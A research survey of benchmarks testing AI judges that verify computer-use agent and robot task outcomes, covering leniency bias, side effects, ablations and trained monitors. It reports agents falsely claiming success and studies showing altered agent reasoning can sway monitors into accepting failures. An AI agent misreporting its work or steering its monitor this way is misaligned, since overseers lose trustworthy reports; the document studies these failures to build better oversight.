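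Going from 360p to 720p with pruning raised the 8B model's accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7% and the 4B model's from 79.3% to 80.1%. The 8B model improved only at recognising successful runs, where its recall rose by seven points. Its recall on failed runs stayed at about 82%.

The 4B model scored 77.6% with spatial pruning alone, 80.3% with temporal pruning alone and 80.1% with both. Combining them saves memory. With 50 frames, training took about 68 GiB with temporal pruning alone and 49.5 GiB with both.

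### Long tasks that look finished

ExeVRM takes at most 100 frames, but the typical recording in *AgentHorizon* has more than 100 steps. *AgentHorizon*, a benchmark from October 2026, draws on 166 hours of people working in 112 applications on Windows, macOS and Linux. It also makes failures by pairing a recording with the wrong instruction, but people wrote and carried out both that instruction and the original one.

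For each pair, annotators wrote instructions A and B, which differ in one requirement that matters, and recorded themselves doing both tasks. That gives four combinations:

| | Recording of A | Recording of B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction A | Success | Failure |
| Instruction B | Failure | Success |

A monitor that accepts anything that looks like competent work will accept all four and score 50%. A monitor that judges only whether a recording looks finished will also score 50%, because the same recording can be right in one row and wrong in the other.

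Even though people had recorded these attempts with care, the correct labels were hard to establish. Lù and colleagues got 850 supposed successes and 850 failures from 425 pairs. Reviewers kept all the failures but threw out 327 of the successes because they couldn't resolve their doubts about them. The whole effort took more than 6,000 hours.

All the failures in the benchmark are smooth, deliberate work, without the loops, crashes and gradual drift of real agents. So the benchmark measures whether a monitor detects a subtle mismatch, but not how often it would err on ordinary recordings.

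#### Tools help some models and hurt others

Lù and colleagues had three open models judge each item eight times. The hard set contains the 528 items on which at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right, and the simple set contains 683 others. Each judge then either received the instruction, every action and up to 300 screenshots at once (direct), or read the list of actions and chose which screenshots to open (with tools). The table shows balanced accuracy.

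| Model | Hard, direct | Hard, tools | Simple, direct | Simple, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 84.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 88.4% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 76.0% | not tested | 94.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 94.0% | 91.2% |

With tools, GPT-5.5 scored twelve points higher on the hard set and Qwen 3.6 27B scored seven points lower. One likely reason is that Qwen opened fewer screenshots, an average of 6.0 per recording compared with 11.9 for GPT-5.5. Qwen's judgments with tools were therefore based on about a twentieth of the screenshots in a typical recording, which it chose by guessing where the problem might be.

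Other differences make the cause uncertain. Direct judges got every screenshot shrunk to 512 × 332 pixels, and Qwen got them four to an image. If the stored files were larger, GPT-5.5 may have gained partly from reading small text that it couldn't make out before. Qwen's score on the hard set also varied with the software connecting it to its tools, from 71.6% with Codex to 51.2% with OpenHands. A developer should therefore validate the whole system, since a score for the model alone may not carry over.

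Looking only at the end doesn't work. With the instruction and the last screenshot, and no action log, balanced accuracy was 49.1%.

#### The pentagon

One instruction is to make a logo with a triangular accent in the drawing programs Inkscape and GIMP. In the 115-step recording, the person draws a pentagon instead of a triangle. They then recolour the shape, combine it with the rest of the design and export the file as instructed. Nearly every step is right, and the recording ends with a finished logo.

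The pentagon stays on screen from the moment the person draws it through to the final design, so capturing more frames per second wouldn't help. The monitor has to identify "triangular" as a requirement, check it on a picture clear enough to count the sides, and reject the attempt if that detail is wrong, however many other steps were correct. If it only checks whether somebody designed, coloured and exported a logo, it will accept the attempt.

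Monitors also report false mismatches between the instruction and the recording. In a task with GitHub and VS Code, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a correct attempt on the grounds that the person had saved a copy of the project in the program's default folder instead of the one the instruction named. GPT-5.5 accepted the same recording, in agreement with the gold label.

### Mistakes that agents really made

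*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is one of two earlier benchmarks that use agents' own failures. It contains 1,302 attempts by four agents at tasks on websites, which six experts labelled. GPT-4o had the highest precision of the 12 AI judges tested, at 69.8%, so at least three in ten of the attempts that each judge accepted as successful were failures.

Most of these judges received the agent's actions and reasoning along with the final page, as a screenshot or as text, rather than a recording. In one attempt, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put it in the basket and stopped, and a GPT-4o judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another, the agent failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had, and the judge accepted the claim. Sun and colleagues examine this kind of misplaced trust more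 closely in *OSReward*.

*AgentRewardBench* also shows that scripts can be an unreliable source of gold labels. The benchmarks' official scripts had a precision of 83.8% but accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that experts considered successful. One script rejected a full sentence containing the expected answer, "Acadia National Park".

*CUARewardBench* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, moved to desktop programs and gave judges the screenshots of the whole attempt. It has 272 attempts by seven agents, each under 25 steps and labelled by people, with 139 successes and 133 failures. The best of the seven open models, GLM-4.5V, shows how much depends on the prompt:

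| Prompt for GLM-4.5V | Accuracy | Success recall | Fail recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe each screenshot, then decide | 82.0% | 92.8% | 70.7% |
| Also look for redundant steps and the first error | 80.1% | 77.0% | 83.5% |

The stricter prompt cut missed failures from 29% to 17% but tripled false alarms, so accuracy stayed almost the same. A developer can trade one kind of error for the other without changing the model.

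#### What went wrong in 53 verdicts

The team sorted 53 of GLM-4.5V's errors with the stricter prompt by cause:

| Cause | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 19 | The judge saw that the agent had set the decimal separator correctly, then argued itself out of it |
| Misread screen | 16 | The agent struck through a line except for the last few characters, and the judge accepted it |
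| Misread action | 9 | The agent clicked OK, and the judge believed it hadn't |
| Missing knowledge | 8 | The agent magnified the whole screen instead of enlarging the text, and the judge didn't know the settings differ |
| No evidence on screen | 1 | The task was to compress an image to under 600 KB, but no screenshot showed the file size |

Better vision would address perhaps half of these errors, the ones where models misread screens or actions. It would not help with the file size, which the recording doesn't show but a script could check instantly.

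#### Letting judges abstain

The team also combined three judgments, one from Qwen2.5-VL-32B and two from GLM-4.5V with different prompts, and counted a verdict only if all three agreed. The published percentages correspond to these numbers:

| | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139 successes | 79 | 6 | 54 |
| 133 failures | 9 | 84 | 40 |

When the judges agreed, they were right 92% of the time, but they reached no verdict on 94 attempts, more than a third. This works well if a person can review the undecided attempts or the developer can discard them. It works less well for an alarm, which must still either go off or stay silent on those attempts. The team didn't test the method in training, where the attempts that got a verdict might be a biased sample, for example mostly easy ones.

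#### When training makes a better judge

In the same test, specialised training often failed to help. SE-WSM-7B, a model trained to judge computer use, scored 54.8%, against 59.6% for the general model it was built on. Its training data covered only 43 tasks, all in the Chrome browser. GUI-Owl-32B, trained mainly to operate computers, was also a slightly worse judge than the model it was built on, and its reasoning was shorter.

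ExeVRM gained 17 points from training on a far wider range of tasks. That breadth could plausibly explain the difference, though the two tests used different recordings. ExeVRM's result on real agents suggests that the range of *failures* in the training data also matters.

### Is judging harm different from judging success?

A monitor can check every requirement and still miss a mistake. In one recording of a project-management task in Trello and Slack, the person completes the work, updates the status and posts a message to the whole company in the #all-staff channel. A monitor that turned the instruction into a checklist could tick every item, because the mistake is an action that isn't on the list. To catch it, the monitor has to compare each action in the recording with the instruction and judge whether the user wanted it.

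Lù and colleagues sort failures into three types. In a critical mistake, such as the pentagon, the main goal isn't met. In a misunderstanding, the person gets a detail wrong, but it harms no one and a small correction fixes it. In a bad side effect, the goal is met, but an action nobody requested causes cost, risk or exposure. The table shows how often judges with tools both rejected a failure and named its type.

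| Model | Critical mistake | Misunderstanding | Bad side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.7% | 72.9% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 71.4% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.5% | 87.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 60.4% | 74.3% | 5.6% |

GPT-5.5 must have rejected many harmful attempts for some stated reason other than the actual side effect, so these figures don't mean that it accepted three quarters of them. The hard set contains 301 failures, including 107 side effects, and GPT-5.5 missed only about 30 of the 301. Even if every miss had been a side effect, it would have rejected about 77 of the 107, yet it correctly named only 56 side effects in the entire benchmark.

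The categories overlap. Posting in the wrong channel is both a misread detail and a harmful act, and which label applies depends only on the consequences. The label still matters because an edit can fix a misunderstanding, but a message to the whole company calls for an apology or a recall. A user given the wrong label could do too little.

Older judges had the opposite problem, raising too many false alarms, when researchers asked them about harm separately. In *AgentRewardBench*, GPT-4o mini had to say whether an agent took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects. Only about 7% of the attempts it flagged had any, whereas more than 60% of the attempts it judged successful had succeeded. Judging by these figures, no more than about 9% of attempts had side effects, so even a careful judge would have raised many false alarms. The question was also broad, since almost any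 extra click could have some effect. When given the final screenshot, the judge found only 32% of the real side effects.

Researchers also differ on whether harm counts towards success. In *CUARewardBench*, an attempt fails if the agent leaves unrequested changes that somebody would have to undo. *AgentRewardBench* records success and side effects separately, so an attempt can count as successful even if the agent does damage. Accuracy scores for success therefore take some kinds of harm into account in the first test but not in the second.

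If a user asks an agent to send a fraudulent invoice, a monitor that correctly reports task success would rate an agent that sends it above one that refuses. *AgentHorizon* doesn't cover harmful requests, and Lù and colleagues warn that a high score on it is not enough to justify deploying an agent. They point to *OS-Harm*, a 2025 benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues that measures the safety of computer-use agents with an automated judge validated against human annotations of safety. A developer who wants a monitor to report harm needs to check it against gold labels for harm too, because accurate verdicts on success don't show that it can recognize harm.

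## Does the monitor go by the screen or by what the agent says?

An agent that emails the budget to the whole staff instead of only to Dana may well write that it sent the file to Dana. Many monitors receive the agent's statement as well as the screenshots, so a wrong verdict can come from misreading the screen or from believing the agent. Sun and colleagues studied this in *OSReward* (July 2026), a test of 27 vision-language models.

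### Scores on agents' own attempts

Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions for websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows, and kept about 800 after checking each other's work. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted the tasks in up to 100 steps. Software discarded runs that had failed for outside reasons, such as a website blocking the agent. Three annotators labelled each of the remaining 1,128 recordings and agreed on 75% of them. Senior reviewers dropped 109 recordings with quality problems, which left 440 successes and 579 failures.

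The hard set contains 284 of these 1,019 recordings, and about 70% of the 284 are failures. The annotators had disagreed about most of them. Reviewers rechecked every candidate and corrected 18 labels, so the difficulty shouldn't come mainly from labelling mistakes.

Each model received the instruction, the last five screenshots, and the agent's action and written reasoning at every step. A red circle marked where the agent had clicked. The prompt included a warning that the history might contain false claims of success. All figures are percentages.

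| Model | All: accuracy | All: success recall | All: fail recall | Hard: accuracy | Hard: success recall | Hard: fail recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 59.2 | 90.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.8 | 95.2 | 78.6 | 58.5 | 91.9 | 43.9 |
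| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 | 73.0 | 92.2 | 63.0 | 30.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 96.8 | 69.0 | 39.4 | 90.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1 | 99.8 | 59.9 | 36.2 | 100.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 99.8 | 46.3 | 31.1 | 98.8 | 1.5 |
| Always "fail" | 56.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 69.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The newest model in the test, Claude Opus 4.8 from May 2026, did best. It came close to the 90% accuracy that Sun and colleagues describe as a common bar for training. On the hard set, it scored no better than a monitor that always answers "fail". But its balanced accuracy there was 69.7%, compared with 50% for always answering "fail", so it could tell some hard successes from hard failures.

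The models differ mostly on the hard recordings. On the other recordings, the scores imply that Claude Opus 4.8 was right about 97% of the time and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B about 93%. On the hard set, Opus was right 70% of the time and Qwen 36%. A developer whose agents mostly fail in obvious ways could therefore use a weak monitor without noticing how much it misses.

Sun and colleagues also had the models grade successful attempts for unrequested side effects. Only minor side effects remained in the set, such as briefly putting an item in a shopping cart. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 58.7% on a measure where giving every attempt the same grade scores 50%. Models tended to give the top grade whatever the agent had done.

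### Failures that look like successes

A false success is a failed attempt that looks successful or that the agent says succeeded. One agent had to run `git status`, a command that lists changed files in a software project. The command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent's account of its work obscured the omission. In another attempt, the agent entered a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the data on the screen weren't zero. The second case could mislead a monitor even if it read nothing the agent wrote.

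In two thirds of their errors, the models accepted an incomplete task. Overall, Sun and colleagues count three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection, partly because the test contains more failures than successes. The ratio also reflects the models' leniency bias, since on average the 27 models accepted about 23% of the failures and rejected about 7% of the successes.

The bias is much weaker in the best models. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 11% of the failures and rejected 9% of the successes. Sun and colleagues write that accepting incomplete tasks was the most common error of every model, but this can't be true of GPT-5.2, whose recalls imply about 45 wrong acceptances and 119 wrong rejections.

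Better agents may make the problem worse. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reanalysed the verdicts on four web agents in *AgentRewardBench*. On the same task, the judges accepted failures more often when the agent was more capable. They also accepted about twice as many failures on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. A capable agent's failed attempt probably contains more correct work, so the failure is harder to spot.

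### Taking away the agent's text

Sun and colleagues changed one part of the input at a time to find out what the verdicts depend on. They also reran models on the same input, with some randomness in their word choice, to see how many verdicts change by chance.

| Change to the input | Change in accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Last three screenshots, or the first and last two | Under 0.5 points | 5–7% |
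| No red circles on clicks | No loss | 5–7% |
| No reasoning, but actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| No reasoning and no actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Nothing, only a random rerun | Little change | 6–9% |

They also tried giving the models between one and 16 final screenshots. Accuracy varied by two or three points, with no trend. From these results, they conclude that the models follow the agent's narrative more than the screen and that this explains the leniency bias.

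The results only partly support the first half of that conclusion. Of the 7.2 points of accuracy lost, 5.4 were lost when the actions were also removed. An action log isn't a narrative in the same sense as "I have sent the file to Dana." If the agent typed the address of the staff list at step 12 of 30, the log is the monitor's best evidence, because it contains that address and the last five screenshots may not.

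The loss was several times larger on websites, where the agent gives its final answer as an action. Removing the text therefore probably removed the answer too. If the user asked for the price of a flight, a monitor without that text can't check which price the agent reported.

Still, actions and narrative aren't fully separate. On Ubuntu, a logged click comes with the agent's own description of what it meant to click, so the log may read "click the Send button" even if the pointer landed on Cancel. Some of the loss that seems to come from missing evidence may come from missing narrative.

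The reasoning had mixed effects. Every changed verdict goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If w is the share that became wrong without the reasoning and r the share that became right, then

w + r = 11.6 and w − r = 1.8

so w = 6.7% and r = 4.9%. Some of these changes would have happened in any rerun, but the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped much more often than it hurt. Removing all the text turned about 15% of the verdicts wrong and 8% right.

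The comparison with the screenshots is also uneven, because Sun and colleagues removed all the text but always kept at least one screenshot. A single final screenshot can show a confirmation page or a finished document, so the small effect of adding more doesn't mean that the models ignored the screen. In *AgentHorizon*, researchers did remove every screenshot, and the verdicts were not far above chance.

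### Does the text cause the leniency?

If the agent's narrative makes monitors lenient, removing it should raise fail recall. The accuracy changes in the ablation can't show this, because accuracy combines wrongly accepted failures with wrongly rejected successes. Better evidence comes from *Gaming the Judge* (2026), which reports that changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions or screenshots, can make monitors accept failures they had correctly rejected. Removing honest reasoning lowered success recall by up to 13 points. Both results suggest that reasoning makes monitors more likely to accept an attempt, whether or not it succeeded.

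A monitor can also have decisive evidence and not act on it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that could use tools to check an agent's result. A single false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, even though the judge had collected decisive evidence. In some cases the judge verified the result, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The note didn't come from the agent, but the finding shows that better evidence alone won't always keep a judge from being misled by a false statement.

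Text doesn't always make a monitor lenient, however. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges received the agent's actions and shortened reasoning, plus a text outline of the final web page, but no screenshots. On 292 attempts, the general-purpose models accepted only 35% to 65% of the successful attempts, and 77% to 89% of the attempts they accepted were real successes. These figures imply they accepted at most about 9% of the failures. The outline gave the judges evidence to check the agent's claims against, and their prompts and models also differed from those in *OSReward*.

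*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that monitors of robots can also be lenient, even in tests where they receive only images and an instruction, with no narrative from the agent. The agent's words are therefore probably one of several causes of leniency. Other text that accompanies the frames or appears on the screen can also sway a monitor.

Missing evidence is another likely cause. Sun and colleagues compared eight models' verdicts with those of the OSWorld benchmark's scripts. On attempts longer than 16 steps, agreement fell from 76% to 57%, and the rate of wrong acceptances rose from 20% to 37%. They attribute this to the monitors seeing only the final five screenshots, which can't confirm that a long task is complete. Missing evidence can also make a monitor rely more on the agent, because without a screenshot of the decisive moment it has little to go by except the agent's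 account. Long tasks may be harder for other reasons too, and the scripts are sometimes wrong.

Missing evidence can also cause false alarms. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran 30 judges on 931 attempts by phone agents. It reports that judges sometimes rejected real successes because they relied too much on the last screenshot or because no screenshot showed what had changed. *OpenComputer* (2026) checks for such hidden changes by having programs inspect the application's files and settings.

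### Judging without the agent's words

Song and colleagues' ExeVRM never receives the agent's closing message, so a false one can't mislead it. But it doesn't receive the log either, so it can't identify what the agent typed if the text was on screen only between two keyframes.

Qwen3-VL-8B was used in both tests. In *OSReward*, where it had the agent's text, it accepted 99.8% of the successes and rejected 59.9% of the failures. In Song and colleagues' video-only test, before any special training, it accepted 49.9% of the successes and rejected about 86% of the failures. It accepted 64.9% of the successes in the part of that test made up of real agents' attempts.

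We would expect this if the text makes the model lenient. But the two tests used different recordings, prompts and numbers of frames, so the difference could have other causes. The missing experiment would test one model on the same recordings, showing it the whole video each time with either the full text, only the actions or no text, and with fail recall and success recall reported separately. Until someone runs that experiment, the case for removing the text altogether is weak, because the untrained model was also less accurate without the text.

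A monitor can instead keep the text and treat it as a set of claims to check. Rosset and colleagues built their Universal Verifier this way:

1. From the instruction alone, a model writes a list of requirements.
2. It scores every screenshot in the recording for its relevance to each requirement and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. It scores the attempt once from the action history and again with those screenshots. If they contradict the agent, the screenshots take precedence.
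4. It looks for unrequested side effects and then gives a verdict.

In one attempt, the agent reported that a captioning model had improved by 6.2% on a standard measure. The page it had opened showed 2.8%, and the verifier caught the difference.

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two older methods on 106 web attempts, using GPT-5.2 for all three. The older methods accepted 26% and 28% of the failures and missed 29% and 18% of the successes. The verifier accepted 8% of the failures and missed 31% of the successes. On another 140 attempts, it accepted only 1% of the failures and missed 32% of the successes. So the way a monitor selects and uses evidence can matter a great deal, even though adding more final screenshots did little in *OSReward*. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of their overall improvement to better lists of requirements, so the screenshots account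 for only part of it. The method also needs many model calls, with 65 for a typical recording of 47 screenshots.

People make the same kind of mistake. After judging the 106 attempts, the annotators read the verifier's reasoning and could change their minds. They changed 34 verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had given an agent credit for listing services that sounded normal for the company but appeared in none of the screenshots. Some annotators may have deferred to the verifier, but these changes are still a reason to have people check the screen for each requirement instead of asking them for an overall impression.

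*EVIDENT* (2026) separates the two sources more strictly. Its judge first lists what the screenshots show, without deciding whether the agent succeeded. It doesn't count the agent's thoughts as evidence unless the same information is visible on the screen. In the all-staff email example, the judge would count a screenshot of the recipient field as evidence, but not the agent's statement "I have sent the file to Dana."

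### More reasoning and more judges

Longer reasoning helped weak models more than strong ones, adding 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.9 for Qwen3.5-397B and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest setting, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8's score in the main test. These gains are useful if a developer needs only a few verdicts, but false successes remain a problem.

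A majority vote of the top three models didn't help much either. It scored about one point higher than the best single model and cost several times as much. Voting works best when judges make different mistakes, but these models tended to fail on the same recordings. If two of three monitors wrongly report that the agent emailed only Dana, the majority vote will be wrong too.

Sun and colleagues also note that for 99% of the recordings, at least one model in the pool gave the right verdict. This figure doesn't show whether anyone could tell which model to believe, since a monitor that always accepts and one that always rejects would together reach 100%. The unanimous voting in *CUARewardBench* gave more reliable verdicts because it left the disputed attempts undecided.

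Random changes in the monitor's verdicts between runs matter more for training than for evaluation. If 6% to 9% of verdicts change, the changes can nearly cancel out in an agent's overall score. But in a set of 10,000 training examples, a rerun would change 600 to 900 labels, and the agent learns from each label.

### Training a stricter monitor

Sun and colleagues trained their own monitors, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B-A3B, on recordings that other models agreed about. They had several strong models judge a large collection of recordings separate from the test, kept those with almost unanimous verdicts, and used the verdicts as labels. About 85% of the recordings passed, which gave 96,600 training examples without new human labels. This filter can't remove mistakes that all the judges share.

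A second round of training used reinforcement learning to reward the new monitor for correct verdicts on about 3,100 recordings. These were mostly false successes that it had judged correctly on some tries but not others. This round hardly improved the monitor's overall ability to tell success from failure, but it made the monitor stricter.

The table compares the smaller OS-Shepherd with the model it started from and with other judges. Cost is the price of judging all 1,019 recordings once.

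| Model | Cost | All: accuracy | All: fail recall | Hard: fail recall | Hard: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $86.04 | 89.7% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $45.44 | 89.5% | 87.8% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | $7.96 | 85.8% | 78.6% | 43.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | $2.17 | 86.1% | 80.2% | 46.5% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.02 | 87.0% | 79.8% | 44.4% | 65.2% |
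| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.1% | 86.0% | 57.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | $1.36 | 76.7% | 59.9% | 14.1% | 55.9% |

After training, the small model caught more than half of the failures in the hard set, up from one in seven, but its success recall dropped from 97.7% to 66.3%. The larger version, OS-Copilot's *OS-Shepherd-35B-A3B*, whose weights are public, did little better, with a fail recall of 60.1% on the hard set and a balanced accuracy of 64.3%.

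OS-Shepherd-9B has the highest plain accuracy of the similarly priced judges on the hard set, a result Sun and colleagues emphasise. But plain accuracy favours strict monitors here, because 70% of the recordings are failures, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini have higher balanced accuracy. OS-Shepherd-9B is mainly a good choice where missing a failure does more harm than rejecting a success, as is probably the case in training. It would be less suitable for triggering retries, since it rejects a third of the successful recordings in the hard set.

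The price difference grows quickly in training. In Sun and colleagues' example, a modest run makes 200 updates, each with 16 tasks and 16 attempts per task, so it needs 51,200 verdicts. At the prices in the table, those verdicts cost about $4,300 with Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. OS-Shepherd-9B, the cheapest of the three, still accepts 42% of the hard failures.

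## How well do models judge footage of robots?

A robot doesn't usually write a closing message, so a monitor of robot footage has to judge from the images. Models do this fairly well when a failure leaves an object visibly in the wrong place, but badly when success depends on whether two parts made proper contact.

The broadest test is *FailBench*, from September 2026. Navasardyan and colleagues screened about 30 collections of robot recordings and kept 14, two of them simulated. They drew 2,197 attempts from these, including 1,176 failures. Three quarters of the failures happened while a robot or its human operator was trying to do the task. In most of the others, a person made the mistake on purpose, followed a script, or turned a successful recording into a failure afterwards.

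Each attempt kept the label its source had given it. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the benchmark by hand and replaced attempts whose labels were wrong or ambiguous, so the uninspected part probably still contains a few such labels.

The models in this benchmark only had to say whether the robot succeeded, not describe what happened. Gemini 3 Flash (2025) did best of the 13 models, with a balanced accuracy of 77%. Gemma-4-31B (April 2026) scored 75%, and GPT-4o (2024) and Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) both scored 69%. Two models trained for general robot work scored only 61% and 54%. The test included no Claude model and no GPT model newer than GPT-4o.

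The averages hide large differences between sources. The table shows balanced accuracy on six of them.

| Footage | Attempts | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B | Mean of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged grasping and positioning errors | 60 | 90% | 95% | 72% |
| Moving items from bin to bin | 80 | 89% | 67% | 61% |
| Picking, placing and pushing on a table | 139 | 84% | 79% | 66% |
| Stacking, inserting, clipping and folding with low-cost arms | 300 | 71% | 78% | 60% |
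| Many skills on seven different robot setups | 300 | 60% | 71% | 57% |
| Assembling and disassembling small parts | 124 | 60% | 58% | 52% |

Natural failures seem harder to judge than staged or constructed ones. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 74% and Gemma 72% across the sources with natural failures, while both scored about 81% on the four sources with staged or constructed failures. Four sources are too few to be sure the gap is real, but it would matter because a monitor in real use will mostly see natural failures.

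### Visible motion and physical contact

Suppose a camera image is 640 pixels wide and shows a workspace one metre across. Each pixel then covers about 1.6 mm. A cup that lands 10 cm from its plate is 64 pixels out of place. A peg that stops 2 mm short of its seat is off by about one pixel, and the gripper may block the camera's view of it. A weak grip may look the same as a firm one until the robot lifts the object.

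The assembly recordings are full of such cases. They come from *REASSEMBLE* (2025), a collection in which people steered a robot arm to mesh gears and insert pegs and electrical connectors on a standard test board. Most models scored close to chance on them. Navasardyan and colleagues write that no model exceeded 60%, but in their own follow-up runs Gemma scored 60.8% on the unaltered footage and 65.2% when software blacked out everything except the relevant part of the scene. With 124 attempts, each score is uncertain by about nine points either way, so these differences mean little.

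It is less certain that contact makes the recordings hard. Navasardyan and colleagues also suggest that this particular board may be unfamiliar to the models. They didn't sort the attempts by whether success depended on motion or contact, and they describe the distinction as their interpretation of examples, not a measurement. Gemma also got 95% in the first row of the table, even though the staged errors there include failed grasps. A person who fails a grasp on purpose may miss by more than a robot that nearly succeeds, which would make the failure easier to see.

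### An apple and a bunch of grapes

In one kitchen recording, a robot has to put an apple in a bowl. The apple falls from the gripper after about 63 seconds, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. Gemma answered that the robot had succeeded. In a step of its written reasoning meant to check the result, it stated that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. The pixel argument doesn't explain this error, because an empty bowl is easy to see. Gemma made up evidence for its answer, as models also do with other kinds of video.

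In another attempt, a robot has to put food in a box, but its gripper never closes. From one camera, a bunch of grapes appears to be between the jaws, but two other cameras show the grapes still on the table. Gemma received all three views but didn't compare them. It wrote that the grapes were inside the gripper and accepted the attempt.

Other errors were similar. Gemma accepted one attempt even though its reasoning had left open whether a toy was in a drawer or only at its opening. It counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. It also accepted attempts that couldn't have worked, such as one in which the bowl was upside down throughout.

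From these cases, Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that the model treats success as the default and requires proof of failure. Gemini 3 Flash may have the same leniency bias, since it recognised only 12 of the 30 failures in the kitchen recordings, though it recognised 17 in a rerun with less randomness. The inspection of errors was informal, with no fixed protocol. It covered a small share of the errors and relied mostly on Gemma, whose reasoning was available to read. It therefore shows how a monitor can go wrong, but not how often each kind of error occurs.

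The researchers measured the length of Gemma's reasoning, which averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones. They take this as evidence that more reasoning wouldn't help. The averages do rule out shorter reasoning as the simple explanation for the wrong answers. But hard cases may lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so only a test that varies the amount of reasoning on the same recordings could show whether more reasoning helps.

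### Cropping and voting

If the decisive detail fills a small part of the picture, it makes sense to show the model only that part. Navasardyan and colleagues did this in two steps:

1. A model receives the instruction and four frames from the attempt, and draws one rectangle around the region that should settle the outcome. It doesn't know the label.
2. Software crops the footage from fixed cameras to that rectangle. The monitor then judges the attempt with the same prompt as before.

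Cropping raised balanced accuracy by 2.3 points, from 77.3% to 79.7% after rounding, when Gemini 3 Flash filled both roles. It corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The net gain of 63 is unlikely to be chance, but a developer who adds this step also adds many new errors.

The gain varied widely, from 10.7 points on one of the simulated sources, where the scene was wide and the decisive object small, to only 2.3 on assembly and a loss of 4.5 on bin-to-bin picking. Gemma gained nothing when it judged the same simulated attempts with Gemini's rectangles.

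Cropping seems to work by removing distractions. Blacking out the rest of the frame helped Gemma almost as much as cropping did, and enlarging the crop to full size removed most of the benefit. But a monitor that sees only the crop can't report anything outside it, such as a glass the robot knocked over.

Voting helped about as little. A majority vote of the three strongest models tripled the cost and scored 78%, against 76% for the best one alone. On assembly, the vote scored 55%. The vote was wrong whenever at least two of the models were wrong. All three were wrong on 134 attempts, or 6%, and judging by the published overlaps between their errors, exactly two were wrong on roughly another 16%, for a total of about 22%.

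### Do specialised detectors do better?

Several teams have trained models specifically to detect robot failures, and the teams report much better scores than these. Navasardyan and colleagues tested five such detectors and the general models they were built from. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Built from | Detector's score | Original model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 62.7% | 62.9% |
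| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.9% | 67.5% |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.7% | 67.5% |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.4% | 55.5% |
| I-FailSense | PaliGemma2-3B | 50.3% | 50.6% |

None of the five models beat its starting point. Two of them, RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, labeled nearly everything a failure, which can produce a high score on a test made up mostly of failures.

#### Guardian

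Robot datasets contain few failures, so in *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) created failures by altering successful attempts. In simulation, they changed the robot's movements, for example by keeping the gripper open or making it miss the object. With real footage, they either paired the recording with a different instruction or replaced the final image with the first one, so that the robot appeared to have done nothing. They produced about 31,000 training examples, including some faulty plans.

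Guardian judged 86%, 77% and 85% of individual steps correctly on three sets of real footage that it hadn't trained on. GPT-4o scored 80%, 77% and 79%. One of the sets came from the researchers' own robot.

*FailBench* confirms part of this. Guardian scored 74% on footage from that robot and 85% on constructed failures like those it was trained on, above InternVL3-8B's 58% and 56%. But Guardian averaged 59.6% on the other eleven sources, below InternVL3-8B's 63.9%.

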